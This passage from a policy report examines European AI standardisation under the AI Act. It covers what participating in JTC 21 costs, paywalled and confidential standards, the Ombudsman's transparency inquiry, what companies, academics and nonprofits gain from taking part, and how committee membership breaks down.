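A dedicated participant therefore costs roughly €200,000 to €500,000 over three years, and about €330,000 is a reasonable middle estimate. The fee is less than 3% of the total in all three cases.

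Three years may not be enough. EN 18286 took five months longer, which would add about €46,000 in the middle case. A funder who wants to support work on a standard until it is finished should keep some money in reserve.

One dedicated participant could cover much of the committee's work. Attending all six plenaries would take 240 hours a year, leaving 1,360 hours, enough for four of JTC 21's five working groups at 300 hours each. This person would cost about €274,000 over three years before overheads, including trips to SC 42. Four part-time nonprofit researchers who each followed one group and travelled to every JTC 21 plenary would cost about €334,000 over the same period, also before overheads, because all four would have to travel and pay a fee.

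The four part-timers would bring more kinds of expertise, though, and could cover working groups that sometimes meet at the same time. The calculation also leaves out the months a new participant needs to learn the procedure.

### Are fees the main barrier?

People who want more independent participants often ask for lower fees, which was one of the most popular suggestions in the European Commission's review, alongside online access to meetings. The review also found that the main barrier was "primarily financial", by which respondents meant more than fees. Many wanted money to pay for people, and said that more public funding could also largely solve their shortage of time and staff. The review warns that support should not stop at participation fees, because experts who join European and international committees have other costs as well.

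The review offers little evidence on academics, who made up only about 5% of the respondents. In the interviews with JTC 21 experts, academics named the lack of funding as a barrier to entry, and the costs they described were mostly travel and time. *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, also describes independent experts as "under-funded". The investigation included interviews with more than ten people active in European AI standards.

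In these budgets, abolishing the fee would save the European nonprofit 17% of its yearly cost in the low case and 10% in the high case, but would save the French academic nothing. The fee would have to rise to €6,000 to match the cost of the hours in the low case.

Fees matter much more to someone who only wants to try the work. A nonprofit researcher who joins a committee and gives up after a month, as some newcomers do, might spend 12 hours on it. Those hours cost €600 in salary, while the fee is at least €1,250, or at least two-thirds of the total. A free first year would remove this problem at little expense to the national body. AFNOR already gives every new participant free training in the basics.

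Fees also add up for an organisation that wants to influence several countries' votes. Large multinational companies do this by registering staff with several national bodies, according to Gornet. A nonprofit that did the same in ten countries would pay between €12,500 and €28,150 a year in fees at UNM's prices. It would also need ten people, whose time would cost another €60,000 at 120 hours each.

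A fee waiver makes it easier for most independent participants to join but does little to help them stay. Bezombes (2019), an AI consultant who chaired France's AI standards committee, said he wouldn't have done the work without a StandICT grant. As a consultant, he would probably have qualified for the French small-firm waiver, so the fee is unlikely to have been the obstacle.

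## Paywalled standards and confidential drafts

Standards bodies make it difficult for a researcher who can't join a committee to influence a standard from outside by reading it and publishing criticism. They sell the finished text, share drafts only among the people working on them, and don't publish minutes or say who employs the experts.

| Material | Who can see it | Who is shut out |
|---|---|---|
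| Finished standards | Anyone who pays; harmonised standards are free on request once the Commission has cited them | Students, small nonprofits and researchers who need to compare many standards |
| Drafts | Committee members, and the public during the enquiry | Specialists who could spot technical mistakes early |
| Agendas and minutes | Committee members | Journalists and researchers who study who influenced a text |
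| Experts' employers | Nobody, on JTC 21's online platform | The same people, and the other experts |

The paywall is a fairly small problem for anyone with a budget. Confidential drafts matter more to AI safety researchers, because a draft is the only version they can still change.

### What it costs to read a standard

In 2024, ISO charged about 200 Swiss francs for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard on how organisations should manage AI, and about 130 for ISO/IEC 23894, on AI risk management. ISO/IEC 22989, which defines SC 42's vocabulary, is free. ISO's website also shows the scope and definitions of most standards for free, but not the requirements.

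Readers often need more than one standard. ISO/IEC 23894 consists largely of additions to ISO 31000, a general standard on risk management, and makes little sense without it. ISO 31000 cost roughly another 100 francs, so an outsider would have spent about 230 francs, or €240, to understand SC 42's approach to risk. That is less than the cost of five hours of a nonprofit researcher's time at €50 an hour. All 44 standards that SC 42 had published by July 2026 would cost about 5,700 francs at 130 francs each, though the actual total depends on their length and on how many are free.

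CEN and CENELEC sell European standards through their national members, which set their own prices, so the same English text can cost several times more in one country than in another. Estonia's standards body is known for its low prices.

Someone who buys a standard usually gets a licence for one person, so they can't post the file online or send it to a co-author. A researcher can quote short passages in a paper, but readers need their own copies to check the quotations against the full text.

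### Public.Resource.Org v Commission

Public.Resource.Org is an American nonprofit that puts laws and legally important standards online. In 2018 it and Right to Know, an Irish nonprofit, asked the European Commission for four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal in 2021. On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, overturned both decisions.

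The Court decided the case under Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's law on public access to documents held by EU institutions. An institution must refuse a request if disclosure would harm someone's commercial interests, including intellectual property, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure, which the Court found in this case.

The Court's reasoning started from the legal effect of harmonised standards. It had already held in *James Elliott Construction* in 2016 that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law, although the EU's standardisation regulation defines a standard as a specification "with which compliance is not compulsory" (European Union (2024)). Private organisations write the text, but the Commission requests it, monitors the work and gives it legal effect by citing it. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness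 and accountability* explains that following the standard can in practice be a company's only way to show that it complies with the law. The Court concluded that the rule of law requires free access to harmonised standards.

The judgment did not settle whether harmonised standards can be protected by copyright. It gives people a right to obtain a standard from the Commission, which is not the same as a right to republish it.

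The European Commission accepts that it must disclose standards that form part of EU law, but argues that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. On this reading, EN 18286, on quality management, became available in October 2026, but the European edition of ISO/IEC 42001 did not, because the Commission has never cited it for the AI Act. The ruling also gives no access to the unfinished drafts on risk management, bias or cybersecurity.

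An outsider who wants EN 18286 should therefore ask the Commission for it before paying. The law gives the Commission 15 working days to answer, with a possible extension, but it can take longer. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, requested JTC 21 documents on 12 May 2025 and waited until 28 August for a reply.

The ruling helps people who have to follow a harmonised standard or want to study one, but it does little for people who want to change one, because the standard becomes free to read only after the last vote. A safety researcher who finds a serious mistake in EN 18286 today can publish the finding and urge the European Parliament or a member state to object, but otherwise has to wait for the next version.

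### Who would pay for free standards

Standards bodies argue that sales of standards pay for the secretariats, the online platform, the enquiries and the votes. If sales fall, national bodies have to find the money elsewhere, and one obvious source is experts' annual fees. A reform meant to help people outside the committees could therefore make joining one more expensive, and could make national bodies less willing to give free places to academics and nonprofits.

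Making harmonised standards free would cost CEN about €2 million a year, according to an estimate published in The Conversation. For comparison, the Commission gives the four Annex III organisations a total of about €4.2 million a year for all their standards work, according to figures in its reply to the Ombudsman. The EU could easily afford another €2 million. But the national members sell the standards, so the full cost would be higher if the estimate leaves out their losses.

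ISO and IEC have more at stake because many European standards are copies of theirs, and a free European copy could replace sales of the same document worldwide. In late 2024 they sued the Commission in the General Court over its decision to release harmonised standards that contain their texts. Among the AI Act standards, the dispute matters most for ISO/IEC 24970, on logging, which SC 42 is drafting and Europe plans to adopt, and less for EN 18286, which JTC 21 wrote itself.

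Not all companies that use standards want free access regardless of how it affects the organisations that sell them. Orgalim, which represents Europe's technology industries, has asked for a "sound, financially viable, and sustainable solution regarding accessibility". Its members pay for standards but also depend on the organisations that the sales support.

The Commission has since moved towards free access. At a hearing in March 2026, Guillaume Roty, who heads its standards policy unit, said that according to the Court, standards should be public, free and accessible. His remarks are recorded in a summary by the EESC (2026), the EU's advisory body for employers, workers and civil society. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) lists access to harmonised standards among the problems that led to the reform proposal of October 2026. Adach writes for OpenForum Europe,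 which promotes open-source software and supports the proposal.

An EU proposal would write the Court's rulings into the standardisation regulation and put standards developed under EU law in free online repositories, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). Readers would no longer have to request each standard and wait for an answer. The Parliament and the member states can still change the proposal, and the standards bodies will presumably press them for compensation.

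The Commission could also avoid the paywall by writing "common specifications", its own technical rules. Article 41 of the AI Act allows this if the harmonised standards are missing or inadequate. The Commission would publish the specifications in the Official Journal, which anyone can read for free. In February 2026 it told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to write any, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory.

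### The rules on drafts and participants

CEN and CENELEC publish their confidentiality rules, and the European Commission quoted the main ones to the Ombudsman. Under their document policy, drafts and other working papers "should not be made available outside the bodies cooperating" in the two organisations' work. An expert would be unwise to argue to the national body that nominated them that this rule isn't strict, even though standards use "should" for recommendations and "shall" for requirements.

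At the start of each meeting, the chair presents a separate code of conduct that protects participants. Under this code, experts who use committee information that isn't in the official minutes agree to reveal "neither the identity nor the affiliation of other participants" without consent. This resembles the Chatham House rule that many conferences use.

Copyright also limits how experts can use their own contributions. Experts assign the exploitation rights to CEN and CENELEC, for the benefit of the national standards bodies. They may keep using their material "provided that such exploitation does not adversely affect the exploitation of the common work". CEN and CENELEC follow the ISO and IEC copyright policy, under which any text, figure or image an expert submits may be subject to copyright. An academic who wants to propose a test method from an unpublished paper would be wise to publish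 the paper first and check that the journal's contract allows the reuse.

These rules leave a fair amount of room, as four common situations show.

Suppose an independent participant thinks that a draft on robustness relies on average performance and ignores rare but dangerous failures. Attaching the draft to a blog post would clearly break the document policy, and quoting it at length probably would too. But the policy doesn't cover opinions, so the researcher can explain in their own words why average performance is a poor measure of robustness. ETUC's newsletter is a useful precedent, since it regularly reports on the progress of JTC 21's drafts and CEN-CENELEC presented it to the Ombudsman as evidence of transparency. The safest time to publish is during the public enquiry, when anyone can get the draft through a national body. Researchers can also publish their own comments at any time,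 as long as these don't amount to a free substitute for part of the standard.

A researcher can check a technical claim with a colleague outside the committee if the draft stays private. Suppose a clause accepts 300 tests without a failure as proof that a system fails less than 1% of the time. The researcher can ask a statistician about this without mentioning the draft. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of passing all 300 tests would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%, so the claim is reasonable at the usual 95% confidence level, provided that the tests are independent and resemble real use. But the statistician might well ask what counts as a failure, and the answer may be in a definition that the researcher can't send. If this happens often, the colleague should join the mirror committee. Annex III organisations have a little more freedom, because the policy refers to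 cooperating "bodies". ETUC, for example, already emails documents to a group of trade unionists.

The code of conduct is strictest about naming who opposed a clause. A participant may write that some experts objected to independent testing, but may not name an expert or their employer without permission. The rule exempts anything recorded in the official minutes, but the minutes are confidential. A researcher who watches one company weaken a safety requirement for two years can therefore describe the argument and the result but cannot name the company.

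Putting a draft into a commercial AI model sends the text to the company that runs it. Unless that company is one of the cooperating bodies, this appears to break the document policy, even if the company promises not to train on the text. A model that runs on the researcher's own computer avoids this problem, though the copyright terms may still restrict its use. Anyone who wants to use AI on committee documents should ask the secretariat first, because instructions on AI tools can change faster than the general rules.

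The ban on uploads can put independent participants at a disadvantage. AI could save experts a lot of time in sorting a thousand comments or comparing two versions of a draft, and independent participants have the least time. A large company can run a model on its own servers, but an academic may have only a chatbot subscription, which the ban prevents them from using on drafts.

### Private bargaining and open review

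The best argument for confidentiality is that people compromise more easily in private. A company's expert might accept a stricter test than their employer wants if nobody can quote the concession in the press. A national delegate can try out an idea before their country's mirror committee has decided on it. If transcripts were public, both might only repeat their official positions, and the committee would take even longer to reach consensus.

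Much of what AI standards cover is unsettled science. Researchers still disagree about how to measure robustness, bias or the quality of human oversight, and a committee of a few dozen active people can easily miss a flaw that a specialist would notice at once. Scientists normally deal with such problems by publishing their methods and data for anyone to read and criticize.

The European Commission provides some outside review. In February 2025 about a dozen officials examined all the draft AI Act standards against a checklist, which includes whether tests are reproducible and whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices. The Commission says they found problems with the standards' level of detail, structure and scope, and with how they fit together. But it also says it is not allowed to interfere in technical content that meets the legal objectives. A robustness test could therefore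 be clear, reproducible and consistent with the Act but still measure robustness poorly.

CEN-CENELEC's answer to concerns about confidential drafts is the public enquiry, which is open to all interested parties through the national members. This was a reasonable answer for older standards, because a formal vote followed the enquiry and the committee could still revise the text. The October 2025 emergency measures weakened it by removing the formal vote after a successful enquiry. Outsiders may therefore first see the text when it is too late to correct it.

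The IETF publishes its drafts, mailing lists and minutes free of charge. Companies still negotiate there, and it has produced thousands of documents, so public drafts don't make compromise impossible. Some of the bargaining surely happens in private conversations, and the delays that Simcoe measured suggest that openness hasn't made the IETF quick.

Publishing more drafts would also bring in more comments, and JTC 21's editors can barely handle the ones they have. The committee could limit the extra work by publishing drafts for information and promising to answer only comments that arrive through a member or during the enquiry. Experts on the committee could then pick out the best public criticism and submit it themselves.

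The need for private bargaining is a stronger reason to keep minutes confidential than to keep drafts confidential. A draft doesn't show who asked for which sentence, and the code of conduct would still protect participants if drafts were published. The remaining objection to publishing drafts is mostly commercial, since a free draft nearly identical to the final standard could reduce sales.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

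Corporate Europe Observatory tried to find out who writes the AI Act standards. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (January 2025) called transparency a key principle for standards organisations, but said that meeting minutes "cannot be shared broadly with the general public" for data protection and copyright reasons. The Observatory then filed a document request for the experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2, which wrote EN 18286.

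On 16 July 2025, while still waiting for an answer, it complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened inquiry 1974/2025/MIK on 26 September, according to *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* (European Ombudsman, 2025).

The complaint relied on the two Court rulings. If harmonised standards are part of EU law, the group argued, the public should be able to see how they are made and by whom. It said a few large companies dominated the work and asked the Commission to:

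- publish the affiliations of the experts
- make consultants declare their interests and name the clients they represent
- publish minutes and working documents
- improve the balance between companies and other interests

The European Commission replied on 12 February 2026 that the Court's ruling doesn't cover documents such as minutes and agendas, which have no legal effect. It said it would have to refuse to release them because doing so would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. It did not argue that experts need privacy to bargain.

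The Commission also said that it didn't hold the documents. The department responsible told Corporate Europe Observatory that it did not receive agendas and minutes directly. Yet five officials from the unit that supervises the AI Act can log in to JTC 21's folders on the online platform, and officials attend the meetings. The right of access covers documents that an institution holds, so the Commission may be correct in law, but this is a weak defence of keeping the documents from the public. Corporate Europe Observatory never used its right to ask the Commission to review the refusal.

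The Commission had less information about experts' affiliations than the complaint assumed, because the platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert, not their employer. The Commission pointed to a questionnaire that JTC 21's inclusiveness group launched in March 2025. In the results, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. But outsiders can't check the results, which are on the members' platform. Independent consultants may also have corporate clients, which is why Corporate Europe Observatory wanted them to name their clients.

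The group had suggested copying the rules for the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission objected that the ban on conflicts of interest in those rules would exclude companies that make AI systems, and with them much of the technical knowledge. That is a good reason not to copy the ban, but publishing affiliations wouldn't exclude anyone. On publishing them, the Commission said only that somebody would have to assess the effect on CEN-CENELEC's business model. A list of employers seems unlikely to reduce sales of a standard, and it would give experts some public credit for their work.

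In a letter of 30 April 2026, Anjinho welcomed the Commission's detailed answers on how it monitors the work and tries to include more groups, but said that important questions about transparency remained. She disagreed with the Commission's reading of the ruling and thought the Court had not decided whether the public interest could also justify releasing agendas, minutes and lists of participants, according to the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She asked for a meeting by mid-June to discuss how the Commission could legally require more openness.

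On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to ensure that the organisations writing the AI standards work more transparently (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Ombudsman can't force the Commission to comply, but the Commission could use its standardisation requests to increase transparency. Its request for the AI Act standards already obliges CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they have ensured that different groups are represented, and a future request could oblige them to publish affiliations as well.

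The October 2026 reform proposal would partly address this. It would require standards bodies to publish a list of all the stakeholders that take part in developing each standard, according to ΕΕΛΛΑΚ's *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026), an analysis by a Greek organisation for open technologies. If the list names employers, the public could count how many of a standard's authors work for companies that have to follow it. A list of only national standards bodies would add little to what JTC 21's platform already shows.

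## What companies, academics and nonprofits gain from taking part

The experts' employers probably include many more companies than universities or nonprofits. A company can often earn back what it spends on standards work, but academics and nonprofits usually can't, even when they improve a standard for everyone else.

### Private return and public benefit

The private return on standards work is what the participant or their employer gains from it, such as customers, contacts or a promotion. The public benefit is what everyone gains from a better standard.

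Economists would call a safer standard a public good. If it protects one job applicant from faulty hiring software, other applicants are no less protected, and nobody can limit the protection to people who helped pay for the standard. Everyone who benefits therefore has a reason to let others pay.

Suppose a clause on testing would spare 200,000 job applicants an average of €10 each in lost time and missed opportunities, or €2 million in total. A nonprofit researcher who follows a working group for three years and travels to every JTC 21 plenary costs about €83,000. If this work has a one-in-ten chance of getting the clause into the standard, the expected public benefit is €200,000, more than twice the cost. But each applicant can expect to gain only €1, so none of them will hire the researcher alone. They could split the bill at about 42 cents each, but anyone who refused to pay would get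 the same protection.

Suppose a company that makes hiring software would save €1 million in testing costs if the clause stayed vague. With the same one-in-ten chance of success, sending an expert is worth €100,000 to the company and costs about €83,000. The company therefore has a reason to send someone, while the applicants do not, even though they have twice as much at stake.

These numbers are invented, but the reasoning is general. Taking part is worthwhile for whoever pays for it when p × b is greater than c, where p is the chance of changing the text, b is the payer's gain from the change, and c is the cost. For a large company, b can be most of the value of a clause, while for one member of the public it is a tiny fraction.

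A stricter standard isn't always better. One expert Gornet interviewed warned that precise but badly chosen requirements could kill the industry. Such losses reduce a standard's public benefit, and people who build AI systems are often the best placed to predict them. Companies can therefore provide some public benefit while pursuing their private return.

### Companies and consultants

At a 2024 workshop, Renaud di Francesco of Sony explained that standards let devices from different makers work together, let buyers bargain with several suppliers, and reduce legal risk, according to Caetano and Amirabdollahian's *Artificial Intelligence Standardisation*. A company gets all of these benefits once the standard is published, even if it attended no meetings.

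Attending also brings early knowledge of a standard, influence over its wording, and customers. One expert told Gornet that they first took an interest in a standard because they were planning a product and wanted to see what the standard would contain. Members can gain this knowledge without drafting anything, and many registered members just read the documents and report back to their employers.

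Companies can gain more from influencing the wording. A standard never requires a particular company's product, but it can describe a need that the product meets. The head of a small company described this to Gornet as indirect business development, in which a country adopts a document that defines a technical concept and the company's product fits that definition exactly.

Large companies can also offer their internal policies as a first draft. Working groups often start without a draft, so anyone who arrives with a finished policy has a head start. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standards work for a long time, told Corporate Europe Observatory that the closer a standard is to a company's own policy, the easier it is for the company to comply.

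Some companies would rather have a standard that demands very little. Academics, consumer representatives and small firms told Gornet that large companies try to keep the text vague, for example by arguing that a field is too immature for metrics. SC 42's vocabulary defines performance as a "measurable result", which is easy to satisfy. But an expert from a small firm said that small firms generally prefer specific instructions. A company that sells testing tools, or whose product already passes a difficult test, also has good reason to want the test in the standard. In those cases, the company gains from a standard that also benefits the public.

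Companies in some other industries have a stronger reason than AI companies to finish a standard. Most AI systems work well on their own, but telecoms companies need a common standard because, as one of Gornet's interviewees pointed out, a phone that can't call other phones is useless.

Companies also get some publicity. Microsoft hosted JTC 21's plenary in its Dublin office in February 2024, and Amazon sponsored the one in Turin that November, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. The European Commission replied that the national standards body chooses the venue, and that a university hosted the plenary after Dublin.

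Despite all this, many European companies don't take part. One expert complained to Gornet about firms that invest tens of millions in robustness but don't help write the standard that will define it. Another blamed managers who can't see a return beyond the next quarter or year. The return is also hard to prove, because an expert who has kept an expensive requirement out of a standard can't say in an annual review how much money that saved. These companies may be short-sighted, or they may be leaving the work to others for the same reason as the job applicants.

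Consultants have the most direct return, because they can sell what they learn. The same head of a small company explained the pitch to larger ones: we are writing the standards that will regulate you, and we can help you comply. Other experts set up private quality labels or certification schemes, which some of their colleagues consider scams. Some clients also pay consultants to attend on their behalf. Consultants presumably earn more from a long, obscure standard than from a short, clear one, so their advice on drafting calls for a little caution.

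Much of this evidence about large companies comes from people who argue with them in meetings. Gornet notes that her interviewees mainly wanted to defend their positions, and those from outside large companies were often the most outspoken. Ten of the sixteen interviewees had joined through AFNOR, so the complaints may partly reflect French experience. But the company experts didn't deny having interests, and one said that standards work is lobbying.

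### What academics gain

Academics mostly gain contacts. Gornet's interviewees said that people from different sectors who share an interest meet through standards work, and that companies and research institutes sometimes later work together on industrial projects. Academics may also learn what companies find difficult in practice, which could suggest a research topic.

The costs to an academic career are more certain. European universities often expect academics to spend most of their time on research, and a researcher's reputation depends on how many papers they publish, where they publish them and how often others cite them. Hours spent on comment resolution reduce all three. Some experts told Gornet that academics who spend so much time on standards are putting their careers at risk. The risk is probably greatest for junior researchers, because a postdoctoral researcher on a two-year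 contract may not get another job, while a permanent professor may have to wait longer for a promotion.

Academics also have less help. A company's expert often has a colleague or manager on the same committee, and sometimes a whole team, while an academic usually works alone.

Published standards don't list their authors, and experts assign CEN and CENELEC the exploitation rights to their contributions. An academic therefore can't list a standard as their publication or collect citations for it. They can ask for a certificate of participation, but Gornet notes that it is hard to define what counts as participating. Someone who wrote half the requirements may get much the same certificate as someone who mostly listened.

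Academics can describe their contribution on a CV, but a hiring committee can't easily check it because the minutes are confidential. One academic complained to Gornet about people who advertise their standards expertise on social media and in applications for research projects without ever having been active in a working group.

The same academic suggested printing contributors' names on the standard, but admitted that one line would be little recognition for up to five years of work. Another expert objected that standards should represent a whole sector, not personal opinions. That is a fair objection to naming an author on the cover, but listing contributors at the back wouldn't make the text anyone's personal opinion. The list of stakeholders in the Commission's October 2026 reform proposal could also credit contributors if it named people as well as organisations.

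### Why scientists do it anyway

In *Publishing, patenting, and standardization*, Blind, Pohlisch and Zi (2018) surveyed 129 researchers at Germany's Federal Institute for Materials Research and Testing about how much they publish, patent and work on standards, what motivates them, and what holds them back. Publishing was a baseline activity. Commercial motives drove patenting, while researchers took part in standards work mainly because they found it interesting or worthwhile in itself. The barriers were mostly inherent in each activity or in the system around it.

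The result fits what Gornet heard from academics, but it comes from a single institute that is not a university. Testing is part of the institute's job, so its researchers may be unusually interested in standards, and their managers may be unusually tolerant of time spent on them. University researchers in machine learning probably have less interest in standards and less tolerant managers.

The survey also can't show that credit doesn't matter. If standards work earns almost no reward, the people who do it will be those who enjoy it or believe in it. Others might join if it helped them get promoted. Blind and colleagues discuss ways to better integrate incentives so that researchers could benefit from the overlap between standards, papers and patents.

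Intrinsic motivation is useful to a committee because nobody has to pay for it, but relying on it for three years or more is risky. An academic may care deeply about how a standard defines robustness and still lose interest after hundreds of comments.

### The EU's attempt to make standards count

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on standardisation in the European Research Area* (March 2023) advises universities and research organisations to encourage their researchers to join technical committees. It also recommends that researchers receive career recognition for this work, and that research assessments treat standards activities as valuable contributions.

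The Commission recognised that this would be hard to measure, because standards, unlike patents and scientific papers, seldom have named authors, so citation counts are little use for tracking their impact. It suggested that institutions use several indicators and written self-assessments that explain what a researcher did. The advice is sensible, but it leaves each institution to design its own system and, as a recommendation, has no legal force.

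The Commission based the code on a study of research projects in Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme at the time. Radauer, Baronowski and colleagues (2022), in *Scoping study for supporting the development of a code of practice*, examined survey responses from 1,020 projects and studied 40 of them more closely. They found that researchers often knew little about how standards bodies work, that the development of recognised performance indicators was "in its infancy", and that exploratory research and formal standards processes are hard to synchronise. The timing also affects credit, since a three-year project may have to report its results before the standard exists.

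The Commission planned to promote the code with an 18-month campaign from spring 2023, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Discover the new code of practice on standardization for researchers* (2023). The campaign should have been nearly over when Gornet interviewed JTC 21's experts, but academics still described a lack of recognition.

It is unclear how many universities have followed the advice, or whether any national research assessment gives a standard the same weight as a paper. The code's passage on careers mentions a European initiative to reform research assessment, but doesn't name a university or country that already counts standards. Academics considering joining a committee should first ask their department, preferably in writing, whether the work will count.

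### Turning the work into papers

Gornet's thesis is a good example of how a researcher can get academic credit from committee work. She joined AFNOR in January 2023 as a doctoral student and began attending meetings of JTC 21's Working Group 4 that June. Her thesis lists an article on AI standards in *Internet Policy Review*, two papers on the same subject at French conferences, and three preprints. One of the preprints, written with Hélène Herman, was based on the interviews with JTC 21 experts.

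Taking part worked for her because she studied standardisation. A meeting that would have distracted another researcher was fieldwork for her, so the time she spent there served both the committee and her research. Much of what she published was also legal and policy analysis that didn't require a seat on the committee.

This option is open to people who study law, politics or organisations. It's much less useful to a computer scientist who specialises in testing neural networks, because a paper about committee politics won't impress the people who decide on promotions in machine learning. That researcher can publish a test method, then propose it for the standard. The researcher gets credit for the paper, and the committee gets a method that reviewers have already checked. But the researcher still gets nothing for the two or three years of meetings needed to keep the method in the standard.

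Both approaches favor contributions that can become a paper, such as a new method or a study of the committee. Finding a loophole in somebody else's clause usually doesn't lead to a paper, although it may do more for safety.

### What nonprofits can show their funders

Nonprofits take part mainly to influence the text of standards. A civil society expert told Gornet that the strategy is to "contribute, contribute, contribute", because participants can't determine the outcome but gain influence by contributing more. That may well be true, but this kind of influence is difficult to demonstrate in a grant report.

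A funder wants to know what would have happened without the grant, but the public record doesn't show who asked for a change, and several people may have asked for the same one. The published text also doesn't show some of the best results. If a nonprofit's expert persuades the committee to reject a dangerous exception, nobody outside the committee will know it was proposed.

Participants also find out late whether they had any effect. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the consumer organisation BEUC, told Corporate Europe Observatory that more people were taking part than usual, but that their impact would only become clear after the votes. An expert from another nonprofit said it had taken nine months just to get access to the documents, which is a quarter of the length of a three-year grant.

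Civil society and independent experts told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were improving the protection of fundamental rights. They were well placed to know, but they were judging their own work, and their organisations need funders to believe it makes a difference.

A nonprofit can partly solve the problem by recording each comment it submits, the editor's response and the final wording, and showing its funder as much of this record as the confidentiality rules allow. The number of accepted comments is a poor measure of the work, because a hundred corrected typos would count for more than one new testing requirement. A funder would learn more by asking which three or four changes mattered most and checking the answer with another committee member.

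Companies also struggle to measure their influence, as the expert with the annual review found. But a company can decide for itself that the work is worthwhile. A nonprofit has to convince someone else, usually every year or two.

Nonprofits also learn early where a standard is likely to be weak, and can use this when they campaign on the law itself. They meet officials and technical experts who may help with other work. These contacts are more useful to a nonprofit that already campaigns on AI than to one that joins only for the standard.

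### Who attends

In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory published a breakdown of 143 people who appeared to be members of JTC 21. Of these, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society.

More than half of the corporate representatives were from European companies, but most of those companies had only one representative. Microsoft and IBM had four each. All four representatives of Chinese companies worked for Huawei.

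The group also looked at three of the national mirror committees:

| Committee | Companies | Academics and researchers | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 (143 people identified) | 55%, including consultancies | 16%, including think tanks | 9% |
| France | More than half | 18% | 4% |
| United Kingdom (89 members) | More than half | About 20% | 2% |
| Netherlands (52 members) | 58% | No figure | Fewer organisations than Philips has branches on the committee |

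Academics have roughly the same share of seats in the French and British committees as in JTC 21. Civil society has a much smaller share in these national committees, which control the votes, than in JTC 21. One likely reason is that organisations such as ANEC and ETUC can enter JTC 21 directly.

Corporate Europe Observatory found most of the names in its count by searching LinkedIn for JTC 21, and said it couldn't confirm every person's membership. Consultants seem more likely than civil servants to list themselves, because they use their standards work to find customers. Corporate Europe Observatory, however, saw no reason to think that some groups were more likely than others to do so.

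The count was also incomplete. The European Commission replied that it could see more than 200 registered experts. If there were exactly 200, and all 143 people on the list were members, companies and consultancies made up between 39% and 68% of the committee, depending on how many of the 57 missing people worked for them.

Gornet had better data on a smaller group. As a member of Working Group 4, which deals with foundational and societal aspects of AI, she could see the list of people registered there. She looked up their employers and found that three in four came from outside government and academia. She calls these people "private", but they include people from consumer groups, trade unions, professional associations and standards bodies. People from large corporations, including the biggest technology companies, made up almost a third of all 218 people on the list.

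The two counts are closer than they appear. In the Corporate Europe Observatory's figures, companies, consultancies and civil society add up to 64%, and Gornet's definition would also include the think tanks and some of the remaining 20%.

Gornet's count is limited because it records only each person's main affiliation, although many have several, and it includes everyone who registered, whether or not they spoke. Working Group 4 may not be typical either. Its subject is the one most likely to attract civil society, yet only 12 of its 218 members came from partner organisations such as consumer and workers' groups. France had 49 members, nearly a quarter, so French recruitment habits probably affected the result.

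Both counts seem to conflict with JTC 21's own questionnaire, in which companies were a minority. The company share depends heavily on who counts as independent. A self-employed consultant could be counted as independent in the questionnaire but as part of the business majority in a count by Corporate Europe Observatory.

The Commission didn't dispute that industry had a majority in January 2025. It called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards, which need industry's knowledge. It also said that clearly more civil society experts were taking part than for other product safety laws, and named ANEC, ETUC, 5Rights, Equinet and Algorithm Audit among the organisations involved.

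Companies' technical knowledge is a good reason to include them on the committee, but it doesn't explain why they need more than half the seats. The comparison with other safety laws isn't very reassuring either, because standards for machinery or toys don't usually have to cover discrimination in hiring. An AI committee should therefore have more civil society experts than the committees for those products do.

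Participation mostly matches what each group itself gains. Businesses send the most people, and civil society sends few. Academics hold as many as a fifth of the places in some committees, which is surprising given how little they gain. Intrinsic motivation probably explains part of this, and free membership in countries such as France may help.

### Who counts as independent

A participant counts as independent if no affected company pays them, which is a test of financial interest rather than neutrality. One of Gornet's interviewees remarked that a lawyer who protects workers will always say that workers need more protection. Some company experts insist that they speak only as specialists, and some of them surely do. The test is still useful because outsiders can check who pays a person more easily than they can check motives.

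The most common difficult case is a professor who also consults. Gornet found that many experts make up for the lack of funding by combining several jobs, including teaching and work for consulting firms. A professor who advises a company that sells hiring software while helping to write a standard for such software isn't independent, even if the university pays most of their salary. There is no obvious problem if the professor's only client is a museum that wants help with its ticketing system.

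Past clients and joint research are harder to deal with. Gornet's doctoral work included a project on facial recognition with IDEMIA, a biometrics company, which her thesis acknowledges. A joint project isn't the same as pay, and excluding everyone who has worked with industry would remove many of the academics who understand the technology. A reasonable compromise is to require current independence and to publish all clients and company-funded projects from the past three years. Three years is arbitrary, but it is about as long as it takes to write a standard.

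A researcher may receive an ordinary salary from a nonprofit that takes money from AI companies, and any of those companies could threaten to stop its donations. A nonprofit that gets 2% of its income from one company can risk annoying it, but one that gets 40% would have to dismiss staff if the donations stopped. Experts from the second nonprofit shouldn't count as independent on any standard that affects the donor.

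Money from a foundation that owns shares in an AI company is less worrying, because the company can't withdraw it. But the foundation would lose money if a strict standard reduced the company's value, so the nonprofit should disclose this funding as well. A researcher who personally owns shares in the company should disclose them for the same reason.

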